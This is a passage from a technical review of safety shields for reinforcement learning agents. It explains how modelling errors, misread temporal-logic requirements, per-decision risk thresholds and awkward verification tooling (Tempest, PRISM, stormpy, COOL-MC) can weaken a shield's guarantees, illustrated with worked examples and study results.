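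The modeller also has to obtain the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write that the usual assumption of known safety-relevant dynamics is "seldom met in practice", and that single estimates from data introduce errors that undermine the guarantee. In the three-cell world, a modeller who tests the retreat 20 times has a 39% chance of seeing at most one fall. One fall gives an estimate of 0.05, half the true probability, and a shield with a threshold of 0.05 would then let the agent walk up to the edge. When data are too scarce to estimate the probabilities, Könighofer and colleagues suggest an absolute shield, which doesn't need them, but the modeller must still list every outcome.

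A wrong model can also make a shield too restrictive. According to *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a shield whose assumptions no longer hold may block useful behaviour or keep the agent from ever finishing its task.

### A car without a speed

Alshiekh and colleagues mention a car that is heading for a cliff and must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Adding a few numbers to this example shows what happens when a modeller leaves out a feature that the model needs.

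The car is some number of cells from the edge and falls if the distance reaches zero. Its speed is 1, 2 or 3 cells per step, and it keeps that speed unless it brakes. Each step of braking lowers the speed by one before the car moves, so from speed 3 it covers 2 cells, then 1, then stops. A modeller who thinks of the car as always moving slowly leaves speed out, so in their model the car advances one cell per step and braking stops it at once.

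| Actual speed | Cells covered while braking to a stop | Distance needed to drive on safely | Distance at which the model without speed permits driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 or more | 2 or more |
| 2 | 1 | 4 or more | 2 or more |
| 3 | 3 | 7 or more | 2 or more |

Suppose the real car is 4 cells from the edge, moving at 3 cells per step. If it braked immediately, it would stop one cell short. But in the model, driving on takes the car only to distance 3, where it can still stop, so the shield permits driving on. The real car ends up at distance 1. The shield then forces it to brake, because braking there has a calculated risk of zero. The car slows to 2 cells per step and goes over the cliff. The synthesis program made no mistake, and the proof is valid for the slow car in the model.

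Adding speed as a second variable fixes the model but multiplies its number of states by the number of speeds. The modeller could keep the model small by assuming the car always moves at top speed. But the shield would then force the car to brake at any distance below 7, so even a car moving at one cell per step would have to stop 6 cells short of the edge. This would be safe, but it would make the shield useless if the agent's task is to park at a viewpoint.

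The environment model can leave out speed when speed is constant. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car that moves 3 pixels per step and turns by at most 7.5 degrees. Their shield's only input is which side of the car is within 60 pixels of a wall. Synthesizing the shield took 2 seconds, and the shielded car never crashed. A car that drives straight at a wall and turns as hard as it can needs roughly 23 pixels before it runs parallel to the wall, so a warning at 60 pixels is early enough. At triple the speed, the car would need about 69 pixels, and the warning would come too late.

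### From observations to model states

Even a correct model protects the agent only if the shield looks up the right state. This is the job of the translation function. In TempestPy the user writes it in Python, and it returns a value for every variable in the PRISM model. For the car, with distance and speed measured as decimal numbers, it could be very short:

```
def translate(obs):
    return {"dist": floor(obs[0]), "speed": ceil(obs[1])}
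```

The rounding needs the most thought in this function. `floor` rounds the distance down and `ceil` rounds the speed up, so both errors make the situation look more dangerous than it is. Rounding to the nearest whole number can cause a crash, even though it seems more accurate. A car at distance 4 with speed 2.4 would count as having speed 2, and the shield would let it drive on. The car would then have 1.6 cells left, but it would travel 1.8 cells while braking (1.4, then 0.4), which is 0.2 too many.

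Other errors are simpler. Many grid programs store cells by row and column, while a model may use x and y. If the function swaps them, an agent in column 3 and row 5 gets the permitted actions for column 5 and row 3. Both are valid states, so the shield blocks the wrong actions without a crash or warning.

Sometimes the observation lacks information the model needs. The valve in Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank must keep each setting for three seconds, so the shield needs the time since the valve last moved. A water-level reading does not include this, so the software must track it separately. Similarly, a single camera image does not show speed.

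Researchers can avoid much of this in a simulation. In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiment with the submarine game Seaquest, the agent saw only the pixels on the screen. The shield needed the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, which the researchers read from the internal state of the Atari simulator. Outside a simulator, a sensor or a neural network has to supply these values.

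Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied what happens when that network makes mistakes. Their case is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway, with a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. The safety model has only 15 states, which combine five bands for the distance from the centre line with three for the heading. Assigning a camera image to one of these states still required a neural network and 5,500 images labelled with the robot's true position.

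Scarbro and colleagues' network returns a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, rather than a single best guess. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. This generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far, compared with a shield that relies on the single guess. However, a large set may have no action that is acceptable in every state, and the run then stops. When the chosen probability was 95%, such stops were rare, and the aircraft could complete more of its runs than with the ordinary shield. At higher probabilities it completed fewer, so some of the drop in failures came from runs that ended early. Scarbro and colleagues did not have to model how a taxiway produces an image, but they still assume that someone can model the aircraft's movements.

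### How small a safety model can be

Developers of shields reasonably reply to complaints about modelling that a shield needs to model only the parts of the environment that bear on safety, not copy the whole simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues contrast this with older methods that compute an entire controller and need a faithful and precise abstraction of the physical world. They concede that the need for a model is the "main downside" of shielding, but regard it as unavoidable because, if the safe actions differ from state to state, there must be a record of which actions are safe in each state.

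The reply works when a few quantities decide whether there is an accident and the rest of the environment affects them only within known limits. In the water tank, for example, nobody has described how the heater uses energy, and the agent has to learn it, but the heater does not change the water level. The safety model can therefore leave out the heater and include only the level, the valve and a few limits on the flow.

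Simplifying the model this way works much less well for a walking robot. One benchmark in Gros and colleagues' paper is a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The accident is easy to define, since an episode ends when the torso's height leaves a set range. But whether the torso will still be up in half a second depends on the angles and speeds of the legs, arms and trunk together. None of these meets the test for being left out, and a bound loose enough to cover them all would probably make the shield forbid walking.

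Small models also take work to build. Jansen and colleagues could generate their Pac-Man mazes in PRISM with a script, but they had to estimate how the ghosts move from observation. In small mazes, they counted how often each ghost took each path, depending on whether Pac-Man was near or far and in which direction. The resulting probabilities rest on the assumption that Pac-Man's exact position does not affect the ghost's path.

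*Shielded Deep Reinforcement Learning for Complex Spacecraft Tasking* (Reed, Schaub and Lahijanian, 2024) gives the fullest account of such work. Its agent must photograph targets on Earth from a satellite without letting the battery fall below 20% or the reaction wheels, which turn the satellite, exceed 80% of their maximum speed. The agent chooses among four modes: charging, slowing the wheels, and two kinds of imaging. In an earlier project, experts had set the safety model's transition probabilities by intuition. Reed and colleagues object that this requires an expert with extensive knowledge and weakens any guarantee.

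An accurate description of a spacecraft can require thousands of variables. Reed and colleagues kept three (rotation rate, wheel speed and battery charge) and divided their ranges into 100 states. These three variables are not enough to predict their own next values. The next rotation rate, for example, also depends on how far the satellite is from pointing at its target. Reed and colleagues therefore ran a detailed physics simulator 10,000 times for every state and mode, about four million simulations in all, with the missing variables set at random. They used the resulting frequencies as probabilities. This creates the same averaging problem as the wet and dry edge. The frequencies are right on average for orientations like those in the simulations, but the model underestimates the risk for a satellite in a particularly bad orientation.

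The shields still did well in simulated tests. An agent trained only to take pictures broke a safety limit in 55% of runs and lost the spacecraft in 11%. Adding any of three probabilistic shields after training cut violations to below 1% and eliminated spacecraft losses, but the agent completed its task in about 80% of runs, down from 93%.

The model's coarseness probably explains part of that drop. An absolute shield computed from it never found a safe action. The three probabilistic shields looked different distances ahead but behaved almost identically. Reed and colleagues take this as a sign that the transition probabilities were too pessimistic. The wheel-speed variable, for instance, records how fast the wheels spin overall but not in which direction, so the shield had to choose actions for the worst case.

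## Why does stating the safety requirement take an expert?

The safety requirement takes up only one line in Pranger and Könighofer's library, and they do not count it among the barriers to shielding. A user can copy that line from an example, but changing it requires knowing what each symbol does. Its threshold is a single number that is easy to misunderstand.

### One line of temporal logic

In the query `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]`, `P` stands for probability, `min` means the lowest that any policy can achieve, and `=?` tells the model checker to compute it. `F`, for "finally", means that something happens at some point, here within 15 steps. The table shows the answers to this query and three variants in the three-cell world. The variants also use `G`, which means "always", and `!`, which means "not".

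| Query | What it asks for | Safe cell | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Pmin=? [ F<=15 "unsafe" ]` | lowest probability of reaching lava within 15 steps | 0 | 0.1 |
| `Pmin=? [ F "unsafe" ]` | lowest probability of ever reaching lava | 0 | 0.1 |
| `Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]` | highest probability of ever reaching lava | 1 | 1 |
| `Pmax=? [ G !"unsafe" ]` | highest probability of never reaching lava | 1 | 0.9 |

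The first two queries give the same answers here only because the safe cell is perfectly safe. If the floor there had a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing into the lava in each step spent on it, the first query would give about 0.015 for the safe cell, and a shield with a threshold of 0.15 would work as before. The second would give 1, because the floor would eventually collapse. Every action in every cell would then have a risk of 1, so none would be within the threshold. Since all the actions would tie for the lowest risk, the pre-shield's fallback would permit every one. Leaving out four characters would therefore turn the shield off, as would using the `Pmax` values as risks.

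A horizon that is too short can also miss a fall that the car can no longer avoid. Suppose the car is 4 cells from a cliff and moving at 3 cells per step, this time with its speed in the model. If it drives on for one more step, it goes over the cliff in the following step even if it then brakes. The risk of driving on is therefore 1 with `F<=2` but 0 with `F<=1`. The count restarts at every decision, so `F<=15` always refers to the next 15 steps, not the first 15 steps of a run.

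For games, the user adds player names in double angle brackets, as in `<<agent>> Pmin=? [ F "AgentCaught" ]`. The named players try to minimize the probability of capture, and all the others try to maximize it. A user who thinks the brackets should list every player might add the pursuer. The model checker would then compute the risk as if the pursuer were helping the agent escape.

Some requirements do more than rule out bad states. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. This is a safety requirement because any violation is clear once the 30 minutes are up. Without the time limit, it is not a safety requirement, because a drone that has not arrived may still do so. A shield can then only block actions that would make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery, unless it forces the drone towards its target.

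### How often people get it wrong

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand linear temporal logic (LTL), which also uses `F` and `G`. The idea came from a talk on robot planning that two of them attended. The speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They first collected questions and wrong answers from 90 students in a university logic course, then gave the most revealing questions to three more groups. The researchers in the table all had some experience with LTL, and 22 of the 29 worked at least partly in formal methods or verification.

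| Group | Wrong answers, English to LTL | Wrong answers, LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students (2022) | 47% | 24% |

Writing a formula, as a shield's user must, was much harder than reading one. The most common mistake was to leave out an "always". For example, `G (red => !crossing)` means that whenever the light is red, the agent is off the crossing. Without the `G`, the formula applies only to the first moment, and a shield computed from it would not restrict what the agent did afterwards.

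Many people also misread "until". The formula `low U clearance` requires a drone to fly low until it gets clearance, but it also requires clearance to come eventually. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 overlooked this second requirement in at least one formula. A shield could not guarantee that the formula holds, because the control tower might never answer.

These error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble. They also told the 57 students to check only the syntax of their formulas, although a tool could have shown them what the formulas meant. Each researcher answered only two of the writing questions.

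Checking a finished requirement is difficult too. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people a map of a capture-the-flag game and a set of rules written in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities. Participants had to say whether following the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing.

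The participants tended to approve the rules they were shown. When the rules allowed a losing plan, participants judged them wrongly more often than correctly. Approving faulty rules is more dangerous for a shield than rejecting sound ones, because it leaves a gap in the requirement. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants preferred English words to symbols, but the words made no significant difference to accuracy. The rules were 17 to 49 symbols long and covered winning as well as avoiding danger, so the task was much harder than checking that an agent never enters lava.

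Different notations may help more. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019), 215 participants wrote requirements in LTL, in a language for monitoring events, or with ready-made patterns for common requirements. The requirements written with patterns were the most correct overall. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) tested a notation that splits a long formula into levels. Its 20 participants, all with a background in science or engineering, answered 86.3% of questions correctly with this notation and 65.0% with the standard one. Both figures exclude people who did badly, so engineers in general would probably score lower.

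Software can also help. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a guided interface to ask temporal-logic questions about an agent's behaviour. Most said they understood it quickly once they could try it out, though some still had trouble with the constraints. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving situations from an international standard into formulas, reports that even people with a background in logic found a debugger useful because it let them compare what a formula means with what they intended. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the fact that experts find the translation difficult as a reason to have language models do it.

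TempestPy users who only want to keep an agent out of certain states can avoid most of these problems by reusing the standard query with their own label. The studies matter more for users whose requirements involve order, deadlines or several conditions.

### What specialists see as the obstacles

For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol asked 170 specialists about the state of their field, and 130 replied. Respondents could choose up to 12 answers from a list to say what limits the use of formal methods in industry.

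| Limiting factor | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Engineers lack proper training in formal methods | 71.5% |
| Academic tools have limitations and lack professional maintenance | 66.9% |
| Poor integration into industrial design work | 66.9% |
| Steep learning curve | 63.8% |
| Developers are reluctant to change how they work | 62.3% |
| Too costly, with no immediate benefit in sight | 26.9% |

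An older survey of the US aerospace sector, *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, had similar results. The 31 people interviewed, from organisations including NASA, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration, most often mentioned education, tools and the industrial environment as barriers. However, *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) found that professionals in Europe and North America intended to use formal methods more.

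Neither survey of obstacles was about shielding or reinforcement learning, and specialists may be too quick to blame other people's lack of training. When Garavel and colleagues asked about research priorities, only 31.5% of respondents chose more expressive and user-friendly notations, while 70.0% chose faster verification algorithms. Yet many people in the user studies struggled with the notation, including some who knew it well. Half of the survey respondents said that universities pay too little attention to formal methods, so most RL practitioners have probably had little practice with the notation.

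### The risk of repeated trips

Someone who knows the notation can still misunderstand the threshold. Suppose the user of the three-cell world sets it to 0.15, expecting the agent to fall into the lava in at most 15% of runs. The agent starts in the safe cell. Stepping onto the edge and retreating from it each have a risk of 0.1, so the shield permits both. Nine times out of ten the agent gets back to the safe cell and may then step out again, so its chance of falling into the lava during a run can exceed 15%.

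The agent can therefore make any number of round trips. The shield never permits an action whose risk is above the threshold, but the probability that the agent has fallen in after n trips is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% after one trip, 19% after two and 65% after ten.

The risk of stepping onto the edge is only 0.1 because the calculation assumes that the agent then retreats and stays in the safe cell forever. But the shield does not make the agent stay there, and the calculation starts over each time the agent steps out again. Adding a horizon of 15 steps (`F<=15`) does not solve the problem, because the agent still has time for seven round trips, which give it a 52% chance of falling in.

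The user could lower the threshold instead. For ten equally dangerous trips to have a total risk of at most 15%, each can have a risk of at most 1.6%. In the three-cell world, however, a threshold of 0.016 rules out even the first trip, when a single trip would keep the agent well within the 15% limit.

### Three ways to treat earlier risks

Könighofer and colleagues discuss this problem in their survey, using a small model in which an agent may take a risky action B at most once if it is to keep its total risk within 0.1 over four steps. They describe three ways to design the shield. Applied to the three-cell world with a limit of 0.15, the options are:

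1. Permit a trip whenever the agent could still meet the limit by behaving safely afterwards, without counting earlier trips. The agent can then make any number of trips.
2. Permit the first trip and block the second, which would bring the total risk to 0.19.
3. Block every trip.

Könighofer and colleagues choose the first option and acknowledge its "clear downside", that the shielded agent may break the requirement. They reject the third because it generally leads to the shield blocking every action, even though safe policies exist. The second corresponds to permissive policies, an older approach that computes a set of behaviours that together respect the limit. They consider this approach conservative and hard to compute, and object that it counts past risks against the agent even when nothing went wrong.

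The objection makes sense for a decision in the middle of a run. An agent that has returned safely from the edge is in no more danger than one that never went, so there is no obvious reason to treat them differently. But a company that must show that at most 15% of its missions end in an accident needs a limit on the risk over a whole run, including all the trips an agent might make, and the first option does not provide one.

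### Why no shield can do everything

Heck and colleagues proved that a shield cannot always guarantee a limit on risk over whole runs without blocking more than necessary. Such a shield must keep every agent's total risk within the limit and never interfere with an agent whose own policy is already within it. Absolute shields meet both demands, but for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield can meet both.

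In the proof, a coin toss sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and the limit on the probability of death is 0.5. One agent would take the deadly door on the left and the safe door on the right, and another would do the reverse. Each has a total risk of 0.5, so the shield must not interfere with either. A third agent would take the deadly door in either room and is certain to die.

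When an agent in the left room reaches for the deadly door, it could be the first agent or the third. These two differ only in what they would have done in the right room, which the shield cannot observe. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with the first agent. If it permits the door, it has to block the deadly door on the right to stop the third agent, and then it interferes with the second. This problem cannot arise with a limit of zero, because any agent that would take a deadly door in either room is over the limit.

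### Shields that keep count

Since no shield can meet both demands, Heck and colleagues propose several that weaken one of them. Their optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken, weighting each risk by the probability of getting that far. For an agent that always heads for the edge in the three-cell world, the first trip adds 0.1. The second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and bring the total to 0.19, so with a limit of 0.15 the shield blocks it. However, the total is calculated as if the agent would have behaved as safely as possible wherever it did not go, so the shield cannot guarantee the limit. In the room example, it permits both deadly doors.

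A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about those other paths. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it can be very strict. In the three-cell world it blocks even the first trip, because an agent on the edge might keep going forward until it falls in. In the experiments it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield.

Heck and colleagues' main proposal starts with a shield that permits only the safest actions and relaxes it step by step. The program takes choices the agent has proposed, each with the full history that led to it, and permits them one at a time. After each addition, it computes the highest total risk that any agent could now incur and withdraws the new permission if that risk exceeds the limit. The choices can come from an existing log (the offline version) or from the agent's runs under the shield (the online version).

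In the room example, such a shield permits whichever deadly door comes up first and blocks the other. The order of the data therefore matters, and permitting an unimportant choice may leave too little allowed risk for a more useful one. The online version also has to wait until the end of a run before it permits anything new. If it updated immediately, it could approve the deadly door in whichever room the agent entered, and an agent that always chose that door would be certain to die.

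Heck and colleagues tested their shields on three grid worlds and a power-management problem, in which a device should serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The next table shows their results for power management. The agent ignores safety, and without a shield it reaches a bad state with a probability of 47.9%. The additive shield, a relative of the one in TempestPy, is applied to each decision separately and limits how much riskier an action may be than the safest one. Each entry gives the probability of a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted.

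| Limit on total risk | Absolute shield | Additive shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, nearly all | 1.0%, 79% |
| 5% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, nearly all | 4.7%, 84% |
| 20% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, nearly all | 6.2%, 87% |

The additive shield made no difference here. In some of the other tests it kept within the limit, but in those tests it often blocked as much as an absolute shield. The online shield kept within the limit throughout and usually permitted more than the absolute shield. It permitted hardly any more for a drone that chose its actions at random, presumably because such a drone seldom repeats the same history.

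The guarantee requires extra computing time and memory. In the smaller of two drone-delivery worlds, with 1,859 states, the online shield could check about 700 choices per second and used 432 megabytes of additional memory, while the absolute shield could check 2,700 and used 1.7 megabytes. The offline version usually needed about 40,000 construction steps to become nearly as permissive as it would get. A modern computer could handle this without serious difficulty, but the largest model had only 87,000 states.

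Such a shield also complicates training. Because its decisions depend on the history, it may permit an action in one run and block the same action in the same state in the next. Könighofer and colleagues' argument that learning still converges under a shield requires the shield's restrictions to stay fixed, so it does not cover the online shield, whose restrictions change between runs. Heck and colleagues tested their shields on agents with fixed behaviour, so the experiments do not show how well an agent would learn with one. Their method also requires the complete MDP with its exact probabilities.

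### What TempestPy guarantees

Pranger and Könighofer write that a shield from their tool, TempestPy, "provably enforces the specified safety threshold regardless of environment behaviour". This is correct for single decisions if the model is right and at least one action is within the threshold, because the shield then never lets the agent take an action whose risk exceeds the threshold. The claim does not hold for whole runs, because the shield uses only the current state and so permits the ten trips to the edge.

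The two readings agree when the threshold is zero and there is no horizon, because an agent that starts in a safe state and takes only risk-free actions accumulates no risk. Pranger and Könighofer used these settings in their experiment with a hostile pursuer. In their other experiment, on a slippery cliff, they used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the shielded agents still fell into the lava a few times during training. The threshold alone does not determine the expected number of falls, which also depends on how often the agent takes a permitted risk.

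## Why have verification tools not fitted into reinforcement learning code?

A user who has written a model and a safety requirement still has to move the shield from the verification tool into the training program. Most RL researchers write their experiments in Python. Tempest, which Pranger and colleagues released in 2021 as the first available tool for shield synthesis, is a C++ program that runs from the command line and returns a table of text. Users had to write their own code to connect that table to the learning agent.

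### Compiling and running Tempest

Tempest extends the source code of Storm, a probabilistic model checker. The instructions in DES-Lab's *Automata Learning Meets Shielding*, the code for a research project that used Tempest, require the user to install 13 system packages with a command for Debian and Ubuntu Linux, then download, configure and compile the source. A missing or incompatible library can stop this process, usually with an error message about C++ rather than shields. The instructions also download the newest version of Tempest, so someone who repeats the experiment later may compile a different program from the one the researchers used.

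A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs to run, so users don't have to compile it. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) treat Tempest as a black box in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, the paper behind that code. They say that using it takes no knowledge of its internals, with the one caveat that it is "easiest to use through a Docker container". The training program then has to run inside the container too, or exchange files with it. Images can also be large. The code for Heck and colleagues' shields, *Artifact supplement for "Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs"* (2026), comes as an image in a 2.8-gigabyte file.

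TU Graz's *Model Checking SS25 Assignment 11* (2025) offered students a ready-made software image but warned that an image for one kind of processor may not work on another. The students had to design a small lava world and compare training with and without a shield, and 70 of the 100 points were for choosing suitable horizons and thresholds. Even though the course was on model checking, the staff had done the engineering beforehand by providing a script that translated the world into PRISM, computed the shield and ran the training.

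Outside such a course, a Tempest user had to write the query, which for a pre-shield looks like this:

```
<PreSafety, gamma=0.9> <<shield>> Pmax=? [ G<=14 !crash ]
```

It permits an action only if the agent can still avoid a crash for 14 steps with a probability of at least 0.9. If the user writes `lambda` instead of `gamma`, the threshold becomes relative, and an action's safety must be at least that fraction of the safest available action's. The two are easy to confuse. On the edge of the three-cell world, with no step limit, retreating has a safety of 0.9 and going forward has 0.81. An absolute threshold of 0.85 blocks going forward, but a relative threshold of 0.85 permits it, because 0.81 is more than 0.85 × 0.9, which is 0.765.

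The threshold is part of the query, so loosening it means running Tempest again. The table for a pre-shield gives the safety of the permitted actions only.

### Matching the table to the environment

Each row of the table describes one state. For the edge, with an absolute threshold of 0.8, it would look roughly like this:

```
1 [cell=1]: 0.9:(2 {retreat}); 0.81:(3 {forward})
```

The row lists the state's number and the values of its variables, followed by each permitted action's safety value, number and name. A short Python script can parse such rows, but it may run without errors and still produce the wrong shield.

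Action numbers can cause errors because the verification tool and the environment may number actions differently. The environment may use 2 for "forward" and 3 for "retreat". If the threshold is 0.85, only "retreat" remains in the row, and a script that copies its number from the row marks action 2 as safe. The agent can then only go forward. State numbers are also unreliable because they can change when the user edits the model, so the script should match states by their variables.

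The environment may not have all those variables. In Pranger and colleagues' warehouse example, a row contains the coordinates of two robots and a variable named `move`, which appears to record whose turn it is. In Tempest's games, exactly one player acts in each state, but in a Gymnasium environment both robots may move during a single call to `step`, so the user's code has to supply the turn. A model's states can also be hard to interpret. The PRISM model in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) represents each patient state by an integer, and the software has to map these integers back to medical observations before a user can state a clinically meaningful requirement.

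The table may also lack some states. Storm explores a model from its initial state, so the table has no row for a state that is reachable in the real environment but not in the model. Looking up such a state in a plain Python dictionary would stop the training run with an error. If a programmer avoids the error by permitting every action in missing states, the shield is turned off just where the model is wrong. Tappler and colleagues faced a similar choice with actions missing from models they had learned from data. During training, they assumed that an unknown action changed nothing, so that the agent could explore. For a shield in permanent use afterwards, they proposed treating unknown actions as unsafe.

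### Getting the mask into the learning algorithm

The next step is to turn each row into an action mask and give it to the learning algorithm. Gymnasium's `step` function has no separate return value for a mask, so the environment has to provide the mask in a way that the learning library supports. The masked version of PPO for Stable-Baselines3, a popular Python library of RL algorithms, calls the environment's `action_masks` method. Other libraries read the mask from the observation. Pranger and Könighofer used both this masked PPO and the ordinary version in their experiments, so adding a pre-shield to an existing project can mean changing the algorithm too.

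Masking is simplest in Q-learning, where the agent keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of every action in every state. Tappler and colleagues wrote their own Q-learning agent, which takes the permitted action with the highest estimate, or a random permitted action when it explores. The mask should also apply when the agent updates its estimates, which is easy to forget. The standard update uses the highest estimate among all actions in the next state, including blocked ones. Since the agent never tries a blocked action, the estimate for that action keeps its starting value, often 0. If the best permitted action in that state is worth −3, the update will use the 0 instead, and the agent will overrate the state.

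A similar mistake is easy to make with PPO. Suppose the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield blocks the first. Masking rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. When PPO later updates the policy, it compares the current probability of each chosen action with its probability when it was chosen. If the programmer leaves out the mask when calculating the current probability, the probability of the second action seems to have fallen from 0.6 to 0.3 although the policy has not changed, and PPO corrects for the apparent change. The program therefore has to store each mask along with the action. Neither mistake causes a crash, so a user may conclude that shielding harms learning when the fault is in the code.

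### Continuous actions and post-shields

A mask needs a finite list of actions, but a steering angle can take any value between −30 and 30 degrees, and algorithms for continuous control output the angle itself. A permitted range could replace the mask, but one range is not always enough. A car heading for a pillar may steer left or right but not straight ahead, so its safe angles form two separate ranges. Dividing each control into a few levels gives a finite list again, but the list grows quickly with the number of controls. A robot arm with seven joints and five levels per joint has 78,125 possible actions.

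A post-shield needs no mask and works with any learning algorithm because it acts only after the agent has chosen an action, although replacing actions can disturb learning. However, Gross and Spieker note in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* that model checking limits their method to discrete states and actions, and the table behind a Tempest shield has the same limit. If the table lists steering angles of 10 and 15 degrees and the agent chooses 12, the post-shield has to round the angle to look up its risk. The safety guarantee then holds only if the model's outcomes for 10 degrees cover every angle that rounds to 10.

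### How long a look-up takes

At each training step, the shield has to translate the observation and look up the permitted actions. Pranger and Könighofer report rewards and violations for their experiments, but not how long the shield takes. Heck and colleagues measured 2,700 checks per second for an absolute shield. At that rate, checking a million training steps would take about six minutes, and checking a billion would take more than four days.

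Simulators that run thousands of copies of an environment at once on a graphics card can realistically simulate billions of steps. The table need not be a bottleneck. The largest warehouse model in Pranger and colleagues' experiments has 186,624 states, so a table of masks for four moves needs fewer than 750,000 true/false values. It would fit easily in the card's memory, and the card could look up the masks for all the copies together. The translation function is more likely to be a bottleneck. If it is ordinary Python code that handles one observation at a time, the program has to call it thousands of times per simulation step, so the user would have to rewrite it to handle observations in batches.

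### Why PRISM could not stand in for Tempest

Older model checkers could already compute most of the necessary probabilities. When queried for the lowest risk on the edge, PRISM can return 0.1 and a strategy that achieves it, which is to retreat. Such a strategy contains only one action per state, but a shield with a threshold of 0.2 must also permit "forward", whose risk is 0.19. A shield that allowed only the best action would leave the agent nothing to learn. According to Pranger and Könighofer, neither PRISM nor PRISM-games, its extension for stochastic games, has built-in support for exporting strategies that allow several actions in a state.

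Pranger and colleagues compared Tempest with PRISM-games 3.0 in the warehouse. When they tried to compute a controller with the best long-run average performance, PRISM-games stopped with an error. For such averages, it requires a game in which one player can always steer play into any region where play could stay forever, and many synthesis problems do not have this property. For safety, with suitable modelling, they obtained controllers from PRISM-games comparable to Tempest's safety shield, although Tempest was faster. PRISM-games could therefore largely handle the mathematics of safety, but it lacked a usable output.

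### Tools that check finished agents

Two tools from 2022 connected model checking to Python RL code, but not for shielding. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) links Storm to OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. It starts in the model's initial state, looks up the trained agent's action there, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each added state until there are no new ones. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no choices. Storm then computes the probability of an accident over the whole chain instead of estimating it from sampled runs (*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, 2026).

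In Gross and colleagues' experiments with their tool COOL-MC, an agent crossing a frozen lake had an 18% chance of falling into the water. A model of a taxi's job had 8,576 states, of which one trained agent could reach only 252. Checking only the reachable states takes much less computation, but it leaves out every action the agent did not choose, and a shield has to judge those actions too. Gross and colleagues planned to add safe learning methods to COOL-MC, so this limit applies to the 2022 version.

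That version also assumed that agents that act partly at random always take their most probable action. Gross and Spieker compared this shortcut with a calculation that includes every possible action. For an agent playing a simplified version of the Atari game Crazy Climber, the collision probability was 0 with the shortcut and 1 with the full calculation. Since agents explore by acting at random, checking only their most probable actions gives weak evidence of their safety during training.

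The second tool, MoGym, uses a different verification toolset, Modest. Pranger and Könighofer describe both tools as ways to verify policies, not to intervene while an agent acts. Such checks are useful to someone who trains in simulation and can try again. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, proposes a cycle of training, verifying, explaining and refining. Its trained policy had a 3.55% probability of a bridge failure. But COOL-MC requires a formal model, as a shield does, so its users had already done the hardest part of building a shield and received an assessment of the agent instead.

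### Installing Storm from Python

Storm also has its own Python bindings, stormpy, which let a Python program call the C++ code directly. For an MDP, they reduce the risk calculation to a few lines:

```
import stormpy

program = stormpy.parse_prism_program("world.prism")
query = stormpy.parse_properties('Pmin=? [ F "unsafe" ]', program)
model = stormpy.build_model(program, query)
m = stormpy.model_checking(model, query[0])

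for state in model.states:
    for action in state.actions:
        risk = sum(t.value() * m.at(t.column) for t in action.transitions)
        print(state.id, action.id, risk)
```

The last three lines apply the risk formula to every action, and for the edge they should give 0.1 and 0.19. The program prints states and actions as numbers instead of names, so the matching problem remains, but the user no longer has to parse Tempest's table.

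For years, stormpy was hard to install. According to its documentation from around version 1.6, users had to install Storm first, then download and compile the matching version of stormpy. The development versions of the two programs sometimes stopped working together, and stormpy did not work with copies of Storm from Homebrew, a popular installer for Mac software. Up to version 1.9, as stormpy's *Releases* shows, users also needed a compatible version of a third package, pycarl. The developers knew about the problem and left the reminder "TODO: Package stormpy nicely" in an early setup guide for stormvogel, a friendlier Python front end to Storm.

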